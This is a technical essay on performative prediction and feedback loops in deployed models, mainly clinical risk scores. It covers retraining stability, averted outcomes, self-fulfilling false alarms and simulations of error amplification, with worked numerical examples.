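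If the response to predictions is continuous, there is always a prediction that comes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this result to two 1954 papers, one by Simon and one by Grunberg and Modigliani. But such a prediction can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method.

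Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by changing the goal. As evidence that the older assumptions fail, they point to public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at a cutoff in the predicted score. Their method retrains on all past data instead of only the latest batch, and picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. They prove that, however people respond, this mixture becomes approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture induces. For strongly convex losses, the remaining gap after T rounds is at most proportional to (log T + 1)/T.

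In the cutoff example, retraining on all past data gives predictions of 40%, 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30% and so on, which approach 30%. Average predictions then match average outcomes. But a prediction of 30% triggers treatment and 28% doesn't, so about half the patients would get treated, chosen by lottery. A lottery could be acceptable for choosing a video, but a hospital would need a better reason to treat one patient and not another.

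The method also requires many deployments, which can be the limiting factor. A platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly d·log(1/η), where d is the number of parameters and η is the permitted gap. This is feasible for a risk score with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with millions.

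### Stable signals under strong feedback

Hardt also allows for strong feedback but makes a more specific assumption about how people respond. Part of the outcome, the "stable signal" f*, doesn't depend on the model. In the example of a video platform, f* might be a video's quality, while the platform's prediction affects how prominently it shows the video and therefore how long people watch. If the deployed model is f_t, the average outcome for a case is

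αf* + βf_t,

where α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the feedback, as before.

The operator retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Without the penalty, the best prediction for each case is simply the average outcome. The penalty divides it by 1 + δ, so

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

If this settles, it settles at αf*/(1 + δ − β). The distance from that point is multiplied by β/(1 + δ) in each round, so retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. With no penalty, this is the same condition as for the hospital. The rule might give values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities can't take, but Hardt shows that the same rule applies to their log-odds if the operator uses the standard logistic loss.

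Penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, usually stop a model from fitting noise. In a feedback loop, a penalty also shrinks the predictions that people respond to, and a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle however strong the feedback is. Suppose people would watch two videos for 1 and 2 minutes on quality alone, and every predicted minute adds two more through promotion, so β = 2. Without a penalty, predictions for the weaker video grow from 1 minute to 3, 7 and 15, and keep growing. With δ = 4, predictions for the two videos settle at 0.33 and 0.67 minutes. These predictions rank the videos correctly, but people actually watch for 1.67 and 3.33 minutes, five times as long as predicted.

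A platform that only needs a ranking can also rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that for any β ≥ 0 the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal, unless the model starts exactly opposite to that signal. If clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, quality eventually determines the order. The error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal, is only guaranteed to shrink by 10% per round, so a hundredfold reduction could take 44 rounds.

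This result is compatible with the earlier examples of permanent lock-in because Hardt assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data and that there are enough data to estimate each kind's average outcome exactly. Neither assumption holds for the clip that a greedy recommender stopped showing after 20 views. There may also be no stable signal to find if recommendations change users' tastes, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues.

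Regularisation is riskier when people act on the size of a prediction. In the hospital example with β = −1, predictions alternated between 40% and 0. With δ = 1 they settle at 13.3%, while 26.7% of patients deteriorate. An average of only 20% deteriorated during the oscillation, because every second round brought enough care to prevent all deterioration. The penalty stabilises the model by making it understate the risk, which reduces the care patients get. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

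### Recovering the feedback from two updates

Hardt also shows how to measure β by retraining twice. Subtracting one round of the recursion from the next removes the stable part, so the ratio of successive changes reveals the feedback:

β = (1 + δ) × (f_{t+2} − f_{t+1})/(f_{t+1} − f_t).

When there are many cases, the formula combines their changes into one ratio. In the hospital example with no penalty, the first three predictions were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The changes are −0.2 and +0.1, so β = −0.5. The stable part is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is the risk without any action. This works even if retraining never converges. For example, predictions of 0.4, 0 and 0.4 give β = −1 and again a stable part of 0.4.

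This would be useful in a hospital because it recovers the untreated risk without leaving anyone untreated. But it assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Suppose β is really −0.5 but the patients become sicker before the third model, so that the stable part rises from 0.4 to 0.45. The predictions are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.35. The formula gives β = −0.75 and a stable part of 0.5, so it overstates both the effect of care and the untreated risk. Hardt acknowledges that drift over time breaks the method unless one knows more about the drift. Random error can also distort the estimates, particularly once the model has nearly settled, because the formula then divides one tiny change by another.

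### Feedback that differs between patients

Doctors can help some patients more than others, so β will rarely be the same for everyone. Hardt's recursion still works for each kind of case separately, but the final ranking can be wrong. For example, with no penalty:

| Group | Stable part | β | Prediction settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, very treatable | 40% | −0.8 | 22% |
| B, somewhat treatable | 30% | −0.2 | 25% |
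| C, harmed by high scores | 15% | 0.5 | 30% |

The model ranks the groups in the reverse order of their stable parts. Group A comes last because its patients benefit most from care. If the hospital started reserving care for patients with the highest scores, it would turn away the patients it could help most.

A larger penalty can correct the order. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 14.3% for A, 13.6% for B and 10% for C. Any δ above 0.6 is enough in this example, but in practice a hospital would need to know roughly how much β varies to choose δ. The penalty works by pushing all the scores towards zero, which again weakens the response that was protecting group A.

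### Replacing a clinical risk score

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe in more detail how a risk score affects its own replacement. They divide the facts about a patient into three kinds:

- "set" facts, which doctors can't change, such as age
- "actionable" facts, which the score uses and doctors can change, such as current medication
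- "latent" facts, which the score doesn't include but doctors may still affect, such as blood pressure that nobody entered

An "epoch" is a period in which one score is in use. At the start of each epoch, the hospital records the set and actionable facts and computes the score. Doctors then respond by changing actionable or latent facts. The outcome depends on the facts after those changes, but the hospital fits the next score using the facts it recorded before the changes.

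The first score, ρ_0, estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for a patient with recorded facts X. The next one, ρ_1, estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ_0)],

where do(ρ_0) means that the hospital computed the first score and gave it to doctors. Liley and colleagues use "naive updating" for the practice of simply replacing ρ_0 with ρ_1. It causes miscalibration because ρ_1 describes patients whose doctors saw ρ_0, and those doctors now see ρ_1 instead.

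Suppose a score shows that a drug increases the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. The records used for the update still list those patients as taking the drug at the start of the period, but few of them were admitted. The new score therefore underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who trust it may stop intervening.

For a patient with given facts, each score depends on the previous one through ρ_e = h(ρ_{e−1}). Liley and colleagues assume that higher scores lead to larger interventions and that interventions reduce risk, so h slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point. The scores converge to that point if they stay within a range where the slope is safely between −1 and 0. If the slope at the fixed point is below −1, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they start at the fixed point. In the hospital example, the slope is β.

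In one of their examples, the function is h(ρ) = 1/(1 + (1 + ρ)⁸). Its fixed point is about 19%, where the slope is about −1.05. Starting from an untreated risk of 50%, the next two scores for the same kind of patient are about 4% and 43%, and the scores gradually settle into alternating between 9% and 33%. The interventions are modest, but the risk is very sensitive to them.

Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. Liley and colleagues compare a crude two-level score with a logistic regression. If nobody acts on the scores, the average gap between score and true risk is 0.124 for the crude score and 0.056 for the regression. If doctors act on the crude score and the hospital then fits the regression to the resulting data, the regression's gap is 0.197. The doctors' response makes risk drop abruptly where the crude score changes level, and this type of regression can't reproduce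 that drop. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might reject the better method.

The analysis assumes that every epoch starts with new patients, that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and that the hospital trains only on the latest epoch. It also assumes that all interventions reduce risk, so it leaves out predictions that make bad outcomes more likely. Real hospitals would deviate from all of these assumptions, so the exact oscillations matter less than the finding that even perfect fitting in every round doesn't prevent them.

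### What a stable model can get wrong

Convergence doesn't guarantee the best use of care either. Liley and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of patient, whose untreated risks are 27% and 73%. If doctors act on the scores that naive updating converges to, 42.8% of patients have the bad outcome. If they instead spent the same total effort on the high-risk type alone, the rate would be 42.3%. The difference is small in this example, but more accurate retraining couldn't remove it, because the scores already match patients' risks after doctors act on them.

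A stable score also estimates a patient's risk with the model in use, but a doctor usually needs to know the risk without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the two, writes the second as E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], and points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include it. In the first hospital example, the risk is 26.7% with the model and 40% without it. The hospital can use the lower figure to plan how many beds it will need, as long as care stays the same, but a doctor deciding whether a patient needs that care should know the higher one.

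A stable model doesn't have to predict well either. Perdomo shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated on the data it induces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/(2s) and γ/s.

Suppose a bank lends to a group of borrowers, 20% of whom would default at the lowest interest rate, and every 10 points of predicted risk lead to a higher rate that adds 6 points of actual risk. The stable part is 0.2 and β is 0.6, so retraining converges to a prediction of 50%. Half of the borrowers then default and the bank's records match the prediction, but the average squared error is 0.25, the highest that any single prediction for this group could produce. Predicting either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.20, with 20% of borrowers defaulting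 in the first case and 80% in the second. Both are performative optima, so even a bank that minimised performative risk would have no reason to prefer the one with fewer defaults unless its loss function included the defaults themselves.

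## What does a clinical model learn when its warnings prevent the outcome?

Suppose a patient on a general ward has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a model predicts that her blood pressure will probably collapse within six hours. Doctors give her fluids and a steroid, and her blood pressure stays normal. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to explain how a successful alarm can look like a false one. The hospital's records now pair the readings that set off the alarm with a label of 0, because the collapse never happened. This is an averted outcome, one that the model correctly predicted and doctors then prevented. If the next model trains only on those readings and the label, it can't distinguish this patient from one who was never in danger.

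### Retraining on 1,000 records

In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, nurses responded to 150 alarms and prevented 30 of 60 deteriorations. The effective intervention rate, the share of correct alarms that lead to an action which prevents the outcome, was therefore 0.5. Here is what a new model would predict if the hospital retrained on the resulting records, and what it would predict if the nurses had prevented 50 cases instead:

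| Patients | Would deteriorate without an alarm | Original prediction | Retrained, 30 cases prevented | Retrained, 50 cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 40% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 250 | 25 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Both retrained models match their records perfectly, but the first group's risk without extra care is still 40%.

The consequences depend on how the hospital uses the scores. If it sounds an alarm at any risk above 30%, neither retrained model will trigger one, and 60 patients in the first group will deteriorate again. If it instead sounds an alarm for the 150 highest scores, the fall to 20% does no harm because the same patients still rank first, but the fall to 6.7% does harm by sending the alarms to patients in the second group. The ranking reverses once the nurses prevent more than three quarters of the cases, so more effective prevention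 can make the next model worse.

Mixing old and new records reduces the effect. With 1,000 old records, 1,000 new ones and 30 cases prevented, the first group's predicted risk would be 30%. Training only on the latest records can make the scores oscillate, as in the previous section's examples.

Liley and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve software. When widespread vaccination lowers the recorded risk of influenza, someone who reads the new figures naively might conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

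### "Victims of their own success"

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) gave the problem its usual name in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argue that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Hospitals usually refit a degrading model to recent data, but Lenert and colleagues warn that this may not be the most effective response.

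A model can appear to degrade without changing. When the nurses prevent 30 cases in the example above, the original model's AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.74, because those 30 patients now count as negatives with high scores. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that clinicians who see such results will lose trust in a model and stop using it. They suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, since apparently poor accuracy with high adherence may mean the model is succeeding.

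Overall figures can be just as ambiguous. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have drifted down in the last year of monitoring. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that this could mean either that care had improved or that the model's calibration had worsened.

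Even a hospital's first model can have this problem, because doctors were already treating the patients in its training data. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model intended to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Sending them home because of that score would have removed the care that kept their risk low. A current example is QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study, so a low score may partly reflect the benefit of statins.

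Replying to Lenert and colleagues in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues wrote that updating a successful model makes the problem worse, because its alarms add to the treatment already reflected in the data. They consider Lenert and colleagues' proposal to include interventions in the model insufficient, because estimating what the risk would be without intervention requires explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

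Predictions that lead doctors to withhold treatment have the opposite effect. In another case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

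### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

The damage done by averted outcomes depends on how common they are. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tried to estimate it by simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023. The simulation used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) from twelve hours of data such as blood tests and vital signs.

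The researchers simulated interventions by editing the historical outcomes as if doctors had acted on these predictions, with effective intervention rates of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. At a rate of 0.05, they changed one in 20 correctly predicted deaths to a survival.

To study retraining, they divided the records into ten consecutive periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, edited the outcomes and retrained the model with the edits in place. After each update, they reset the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. They then measured specificity, the share of surviving patients the model doesn't flag.

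The study had two further scenarios. In one, developers built a mortality model after a kidney model had been in use. In the other, both models ran at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published results:

| Scenario | Measure | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained once | Specificity | 9–39% |
| Mortality model built after a kidney model was in use | Specificity | 8–15% |
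| Both models in use at once | Effective accuracy | 1–28% |

In the preprint, one round of retraining at a rate of only 0.05 reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. At those specificities, the original model would have raised false alarms for 56% of survivors and the retrained model for 73%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when warnings avert outcomes.

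The 39% loss of specificity in this example is at the top of the published range, yet it occurred at the lowest intervention rate above zero. It would be surprising if preventing one death in 20 reduced specificity that much.

### How much of the loss comes from prevented deaths?

Vaid and colleagues also simulated "neglect", in which staff pay too little attention to patients whom the model classifies as safe. In the retraining scenario, they changed 1% of true negatives into deaths, regardless of the intervention rate.

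A 1% death rate from neglect among true negatives matters because far more patients survive than die. The Mount Sinai data include 1,074 deaths in one half and 23,053 predictions in what appears to be the same half, which suggests a death rate of about 4.7%. Among 10,000 such patients, 466 would die, and a model with 90% sensitivity would flag 419 of them. An effective intervention rate of 0.05 would prevent 21 of these deaths. With a specificity of 0.44, the model would also produce about 4,200 true negatives, and neglect would cause 42 deaths among them. The simulated model would therefore cause twice as many deaths as it prevented, and a hospital should withdraw it whether or not it planned to retrain. With a death rate of 10%, the model would prevent 45 deaths and cause 40.

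Neglect also has a large effect on specificity. The neglected patients have low scores, so the threshold must fall a long way before the model catches 90% of all deaths again. We can estimate the effect by leaving every patient's score unchanged, editing only the outcomes and resetting the threshold. The table assumes that deaths below the original threshold are spread evenly across the scores there:

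| Edited outcomes | Specificity, 4.7% death rate | Specificity, 10% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Prevention only, at a rate of 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Neglect only | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The simulation's result was 0.27, so neglect could explain most of the loss in this example, whereas prevention explains very little. If the risk of death instead falls steadily to zero below the threshold, the figures for neglect alone are about 0.30 and 0.37, and its effect is still much larger than that of prevention. These estimates are rough, partly because the example with a specificity of 0.44 comes from the Boston data, where the death rate may differ.

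The calculation also shows a problem with how the study appears to score its models. Vaid and colleagues say they kept earlier edits in place when evaluating each retrained model. In the table, specificity falls even though the model's scores never change, because the edited outcomes enter the evaluation. The AUC falls for the same reason. Neglect alone would reduce it from 0.82 to about 0.77 with a death rate of 4.7%, or to 0.80 with a death rate of 10%, while prevention at a rate of 0.05 would barely change it. So between a quarter and about 60% of the reported fall in AUC could occur even if retraining did not damage the model.

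Deaths from neglect are real within the simulated hospital, so it is reasonable to include them when measuring how well the model predicts outcomes there. But the original model would do worse on those outcomes too. Measuring the effect of retraining would require comparing the original and retrained models on the same outcomes, ideally those from before any edits.

Two other results fit the explanation that neglect causes much of the loss. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an intervention rate of 0.05 and to 0.41 at a rate of 0.5, so a tenfold increase in the rate raised the relative loss only from 20% to 31%. If the loss grew linearly with the rate, about 19% would remain with no intervention. But prevention could also produce this pattern if its effect levels off quickly.

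The other result comes from an attempt to fix retraining by removing patients from the training data if staff had acted on a positive prediction. The researchers also tried marking such patients. Both remedies mostly restored a measure that combines the share of deaths caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but they didn't restore specificity. Removal leaves neglected patients in the data because their predictions were negative.

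Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main retraining results include neglect. My estimate also assumes that the baseline, which they describe as laboratory conditions, contains no neglect. If the baseline does contain neglect, neglect can't explain the difference between the baseline and the other results.

Averted outcomes can still degrade a retrained model when alarms are highly effective. At an effectiveness rate of 0.5, prevention alone would reduce specificity from 0.44 to about 0.24 in the same calculation. The simulation supports the mechanism Lenert and colleagues described, but it's weak evidence that a model preventing only 5% of the deaths it predicts will quickly ruin the model that replaces it.

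### One model contaminating another

Preventing one outcome can also affect models that predict another. If a kidney model helps doctors prevent kidney injury, some patients who would have died from the injury survive. The records used to train a later mortality model will then contain the same dangerous early readings, followed by survival.

Vaid and colleagues counted a death as linked to kidney injury if it occurred within 72 hours of the injury. Of the 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data, 404 were linked by this definition. With the kidney model in use, 18 of these deaths became survivals at a rate of 0.05 and 185 at a rate of 0.5. The later model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher rate.

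Neglect matters less here because the researchers applied it to only 1% of the patients whose kidney injury the first model had missed. Yet specificity fell more with the first 18 edited deaths, under 2% of the total, than with the next 167. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of that first drop.

Such contamination could accumulate, since models for kidney injury, sepsis and pneumonia can all prevent deaths. Diagnostic models can also contribute if they help sicker patients get care sooner, because that weakens the link between severe illness and death that a later mortality model would learn. They don't invalidate their own labels, though, since treatment can't change whether a patient already had a condition when the model assessed them.

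The developers of that later model may not know which patients an earlier model affected. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a summary of the study from the University of Michigan, one of the institutions involved, warns that any data from these patients may be unsuitable for training. Taken literally, this could rule out most records in a hospital that uses many models. More practically, the researchers recommend recording when and how staff act on predictions.

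In the scenario with two models in use at once, neither model is retrained. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, so the simulation counts the other model's earlier prediction as invalid. "Effective accuracy" is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct. When doctors changed care after 75% of correct alarms, this share fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

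That decline comes almost entirely from the counting rule. The simulation invalidated 25% of kidney predictions and 30% of mortality predictions, and reducing the original accuracies by those percentages gives 0.34 for both. The result therefore measures how often predictions become outdated, but an outdated prediction can still be correct. When doctors acted on only 10% of correct alarms, fewer than 1% of predictions became invalid. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every relevant prediction after a change in treatment, which would require new measurements each time.

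## What does a clinical model learn when its mistakes come true?

When doctors prevent a death that a model correctly predicted, the prediction looks wrong. Treatment decisions can also make a wrong prediction look correct. Suppose a model misjudges a cancer patient as terminal. Doctors switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies of a cancer that was curable. The hospital records a death that the model predicted, and the next model trains on that record. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case as a "self-fulfilling prediction" and warn about it particularly for systems that learn continuously. Researchers call this cycle error amplification because the model's mistakes become labels and retraining reinforces them.

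### 180 false alarms that come true

Suppose 100 of 1,000 intensive-care patients will die whatever doctors do. A model flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 patients who would survive with treatment, a false positive rate of 0.2. If doctors give all the flagged patients palliative care and all of them die, the hospital records 280 deaths.

| | If everyone were treated | In the records |
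|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Alarms followed by death | 80 of 260 (31%) | 260 of 260 (100%) |
| Deaths the model flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 260 of 280 (93%) |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |

Every alarm looks right. The only bad sign is the number of deaths, which the hospital might put down to sicker patients.

Doctors' own predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest whose doctors expect a very poor recovery at best. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because withdrawing life support ended any chance of seeing him recover.

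Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They had 38 experts review 1,431 deaths at one US centre, most of them after withdrawal of life support, and estimate each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, but all the reviewers did so in only 15.9%. At a threshold of 10%, the figures were 14.2% and 1.3%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Most of these patients probably had little chance, but a model trained on the records would count every death as one that treatment couldn't have prevented.

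### Simulating the loop

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The models predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate and blood tests. Each update had four steps:

1. The current model classifies every patient in a new batch.
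2. If it predicts death for a patient who really survived, the simulation changes the label to death with probability γ, which represents the doctors' trust in the model. All other labels stay the same.
3. The model trains on the edited batch, in some versions together with older records.
4. The researchers reset the alarm threshold to restore the target false positive rate, such as 20%, on the recorded data.

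One experiment used shuffled records, to remove any change over time, and repeatedly updated a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. On separate patients with unedited labels, the model's false positive rate kept rising while its AUC stayed flat.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose retraining never changes the order in which the model ranks patients. After the first batch in the example above, the records contain 720 survivors, none of them flagged. To restore a false positive rate of 20%, the hospital lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of them. In the next batch, the model will flag 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900 patients who would survive with treatment, so the true rate is 36%. Here is how it continues if the hospital resets the threshold using only the latest 1,000 records, or all records including an original 1,000 with correct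 labels:

| Updates | True false positive rate, latest records only | True false positive rate, all records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% |
| 3 | 59% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 47% |

The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it never changes. Adam and colleagues also tried keeping the threshold fixed, which made the problem worse, presumably because training on too many deaths raises the scores.

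The damage does sometimes show up in AUC, though. Another experiment, with the records in order by year, used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can learn much more detailed patterns. Without the feedback loop, a random forest updated every year had a much higher AUC than one trained on the first two years and never updated. With the loop, the updated model did worse than the old one, which was out of date but had been trained on correct labels.

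Leaving a model unchanged protects the model but does not protect patients. In the example, 180 false alarms would still come true for every 1,000 patients.

How the hospital updates the model also matters. With logistic regression, the false positive rate rose fastest when each update made one small adjustment using only the newest records. Full retraining on only the past year was also among the worst methods, while using all records, including the original ones, was among the best. This reverses earlier advice from Nestor and colleagues, who found in 2019 that retraining on the past year worked best at this hospital because the model adapted quickly when the record system changed.

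### Doctors who trust the model less

Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who follow the model in only 50% to 90% of cases and otherwise use their own judgement. This slowed the rise in false positives considerably. The doctors' own false positive rate, whether 1% or 20%, made little difference.

In another version, the simulated doctors' trust in the model equalled 1 minus its latest false positive rate, so they trusted it less as that rate rose. This helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with random forests. As the random forest's threshold rose over time, the model raised fewer false alarms on the original training patients, and the doctors trusted it more.

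The rule also requires information that doctors wouldn't get from experience, since the simulation calculated the false positive rate from the original, correctly labelled records. If wrongly flagged patients die whenever doctors follow an alarm, doctors can discover the model's mistakes only from the alarms they ignore.

A rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model flagged, which went from 80% to 93% in the example, may be a warning sign of a loop. A hospital that didn't suspect one could easily mistake the rise for an improvement in the model. Adam and colleagues turned this sign into a statistical test. For a model trained on only 100 patients, with an initial false positive rate of 20%, the test detected the loop after 30 new patients, but by then the false positive rate had reached 46%. With 1,000 training patients, the test detected the loop after 20 new patients, when the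 false positive rate was still 19%.

### Throwing away suspect records

If some labels are false, the hospital could discard the suspect records before retraining. Adam and colleagues compared three rules for doing so. Applied to the example, where recorded deaths rose from an expected 10% to 28%, they give:

| Rule | Records dropped | False deaths left | True deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 180 | 100 |
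| Drop every flagged patient | 260 | 0 | 20 |
| Drop the excess deaths at random | 180 | about 64 | about 36 |
| Drop the flagged patients with the lowest scores | 47 | at least 133 | at most 100 |

Dropping every flagged patient worked best in the simulation, nearly matching an ideal method that removed exactly the false labels. Random dropping was nearly as good, and dropping low scores was worse than random. Adam and colleagues suggest that the data violated the assumptions behind the low-score rule, such as good initial calibration. But their printed formula for this rule removes 18% of the flagged patients, while the random rule removes 18% of all patients. If their code followed the formula, a simpler explanation may be that the low-score rule dropped too few records to have much effect.

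Dropping flagged patients also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so some of its benefit may be specific to these data. It also means the model can learn about the highest-risk patients only from old records. Balcarcel and colleagues raise a similar concern about ECMO, the machine that adds oxygen to the blood. If a model keeps excluding certain patients from it, nobody will notice when better technology improves their chances. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes the milder option of keeping outcomes that earlier decisions influenced but giving them less weight.

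### Choosing a model that degrades slowly

The same group next looked at what developers can do before a model goes into use. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested neural networks of different sizes on MIMIC-IV and on two non-medical data sets about incomes and credit. They wrote the recorded label ŷ as

ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if the model predicts 1, y = 0 and z = 1; otherwise ŷ = 0.

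Here y is the true label, and z is 1 with probability p, the chance that a false alarm comes true. Nearly all the experiments use p = 1.

Adam and colleagues started with the alarm threshold. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of deaths the model predicts. On MIMIC-IV, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score cut the rate to 0.09, and the resulting model had a better AUC on average after the first few years of updates. They therefore recommend simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold that performs best over the whole period. If there is too little data to run the simulation, they suggest choosing the threshold with the lowest false positive rate that still gives clinically acceptable results.

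No single false positive rate is safe everywhere, because the damage also depends on how common the outcome is. A false positive rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of all labels if 99% of patients survive, but only 0.01% if 1% survive.

Larger networks degraded faster. Network size made no clear difference at an initial false positive rate of 0.1, but at 0.2 a network with four hidden layers lost far more AUC than logistic regression. Without error amplification, the large network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Its flexibility lets it learn both real patterns and false labels. Standard techniques that limit this flexibility substantially reduced the damage.

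However, this comparison may make logistic regression look better than it is. In the group's earlier paper, logistic regression's AUC stayed flat while its false positives rose, so a stable AUC doesn't show that the simpler model is safe.

When the model kept all its old data, updating after every 500 records was no worse than updating after every 2,500. With a sliding window, which discards old records as new ones arrive, frequent updates did much more damage. Once the original records have left the window, the model has influenced all the data it trains on.

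Hospitals often test a new model in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its predictions about real patients. Adam and colleagues point out that such trials can't detect error amplification, because hidden predictions can't change anyone's care.

### Why methods for random errors struggle

A hospital that knows its model's original false positive rate can estimate how many labels are false, but finding out which ones is much harder. In the example, the 720 recorded survivors are 80% of the true number, so the true number is 900 and 180 of the recorded deaths are false.

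Most methods for cleaning labels assume that errors occur at random. If a clerk mistyped the outcomes of 20% of survivors, each wrong label would stand out among similar patients with correct ones. Error amplification puts all the false labels among patients with high scores. If every false alarm comes true, the new data contain no survivors with high scores, so the false labels don't stand out.

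Adam and colleagues tested two methods that estimate how much each record helps or harms predictions on clean data. On the income data, both methods beat chance at finding random errors, but errors from the feedback loop were harder to find. On the credit data, neither method beat chance at finding errors from the loop. The tests used only 200 new records because the methods need so much computation.

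Another approach corrects the predictions without identifying individual errors. It assumes that

recorded risk = α + (1 − α) × true risk,

where α is the false positive rate. With α = 0.2, a true risk of 10% becomes a recorded risk of 28%, which matches the overall death rate in the example. But the formula gives every survivor the same 20% chance of a false label. In the simulation that chance is 100% for survivors above the threshold and zero for those below it.

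The correction still helped somewhat on the hospital data. A method that gives less weight to records that conflict with clean data helped more, but it did worse than ordinary retraining when there was no error amplification. Dropping every flagged patient again worked best.

### What the simulations leave out

Both papers describe a worst case. Setting p = 1 means that doctors follow every false alarm and every misjudged patient then dies. In practice, doctors overrule models, and some patients survive with less treatment. The loop also can't start unless the model's predictions change care. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study with written cases, a model's estimates made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but didn't change their decisions about palliative care or advance care planning.

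Even partial resistance to a model's false alarms reduces its degradation. Adam and colleagues compared two models. The first had a false positive rate of 0.2, and half of its false alarms came true. The second had a rate of 0.1, and all of its false alarms came true. Both initially corrupted about the same number of labels, but the first model degraded less because its false labels were scattered among correctly labelled patients with similar scores and so had less influence.

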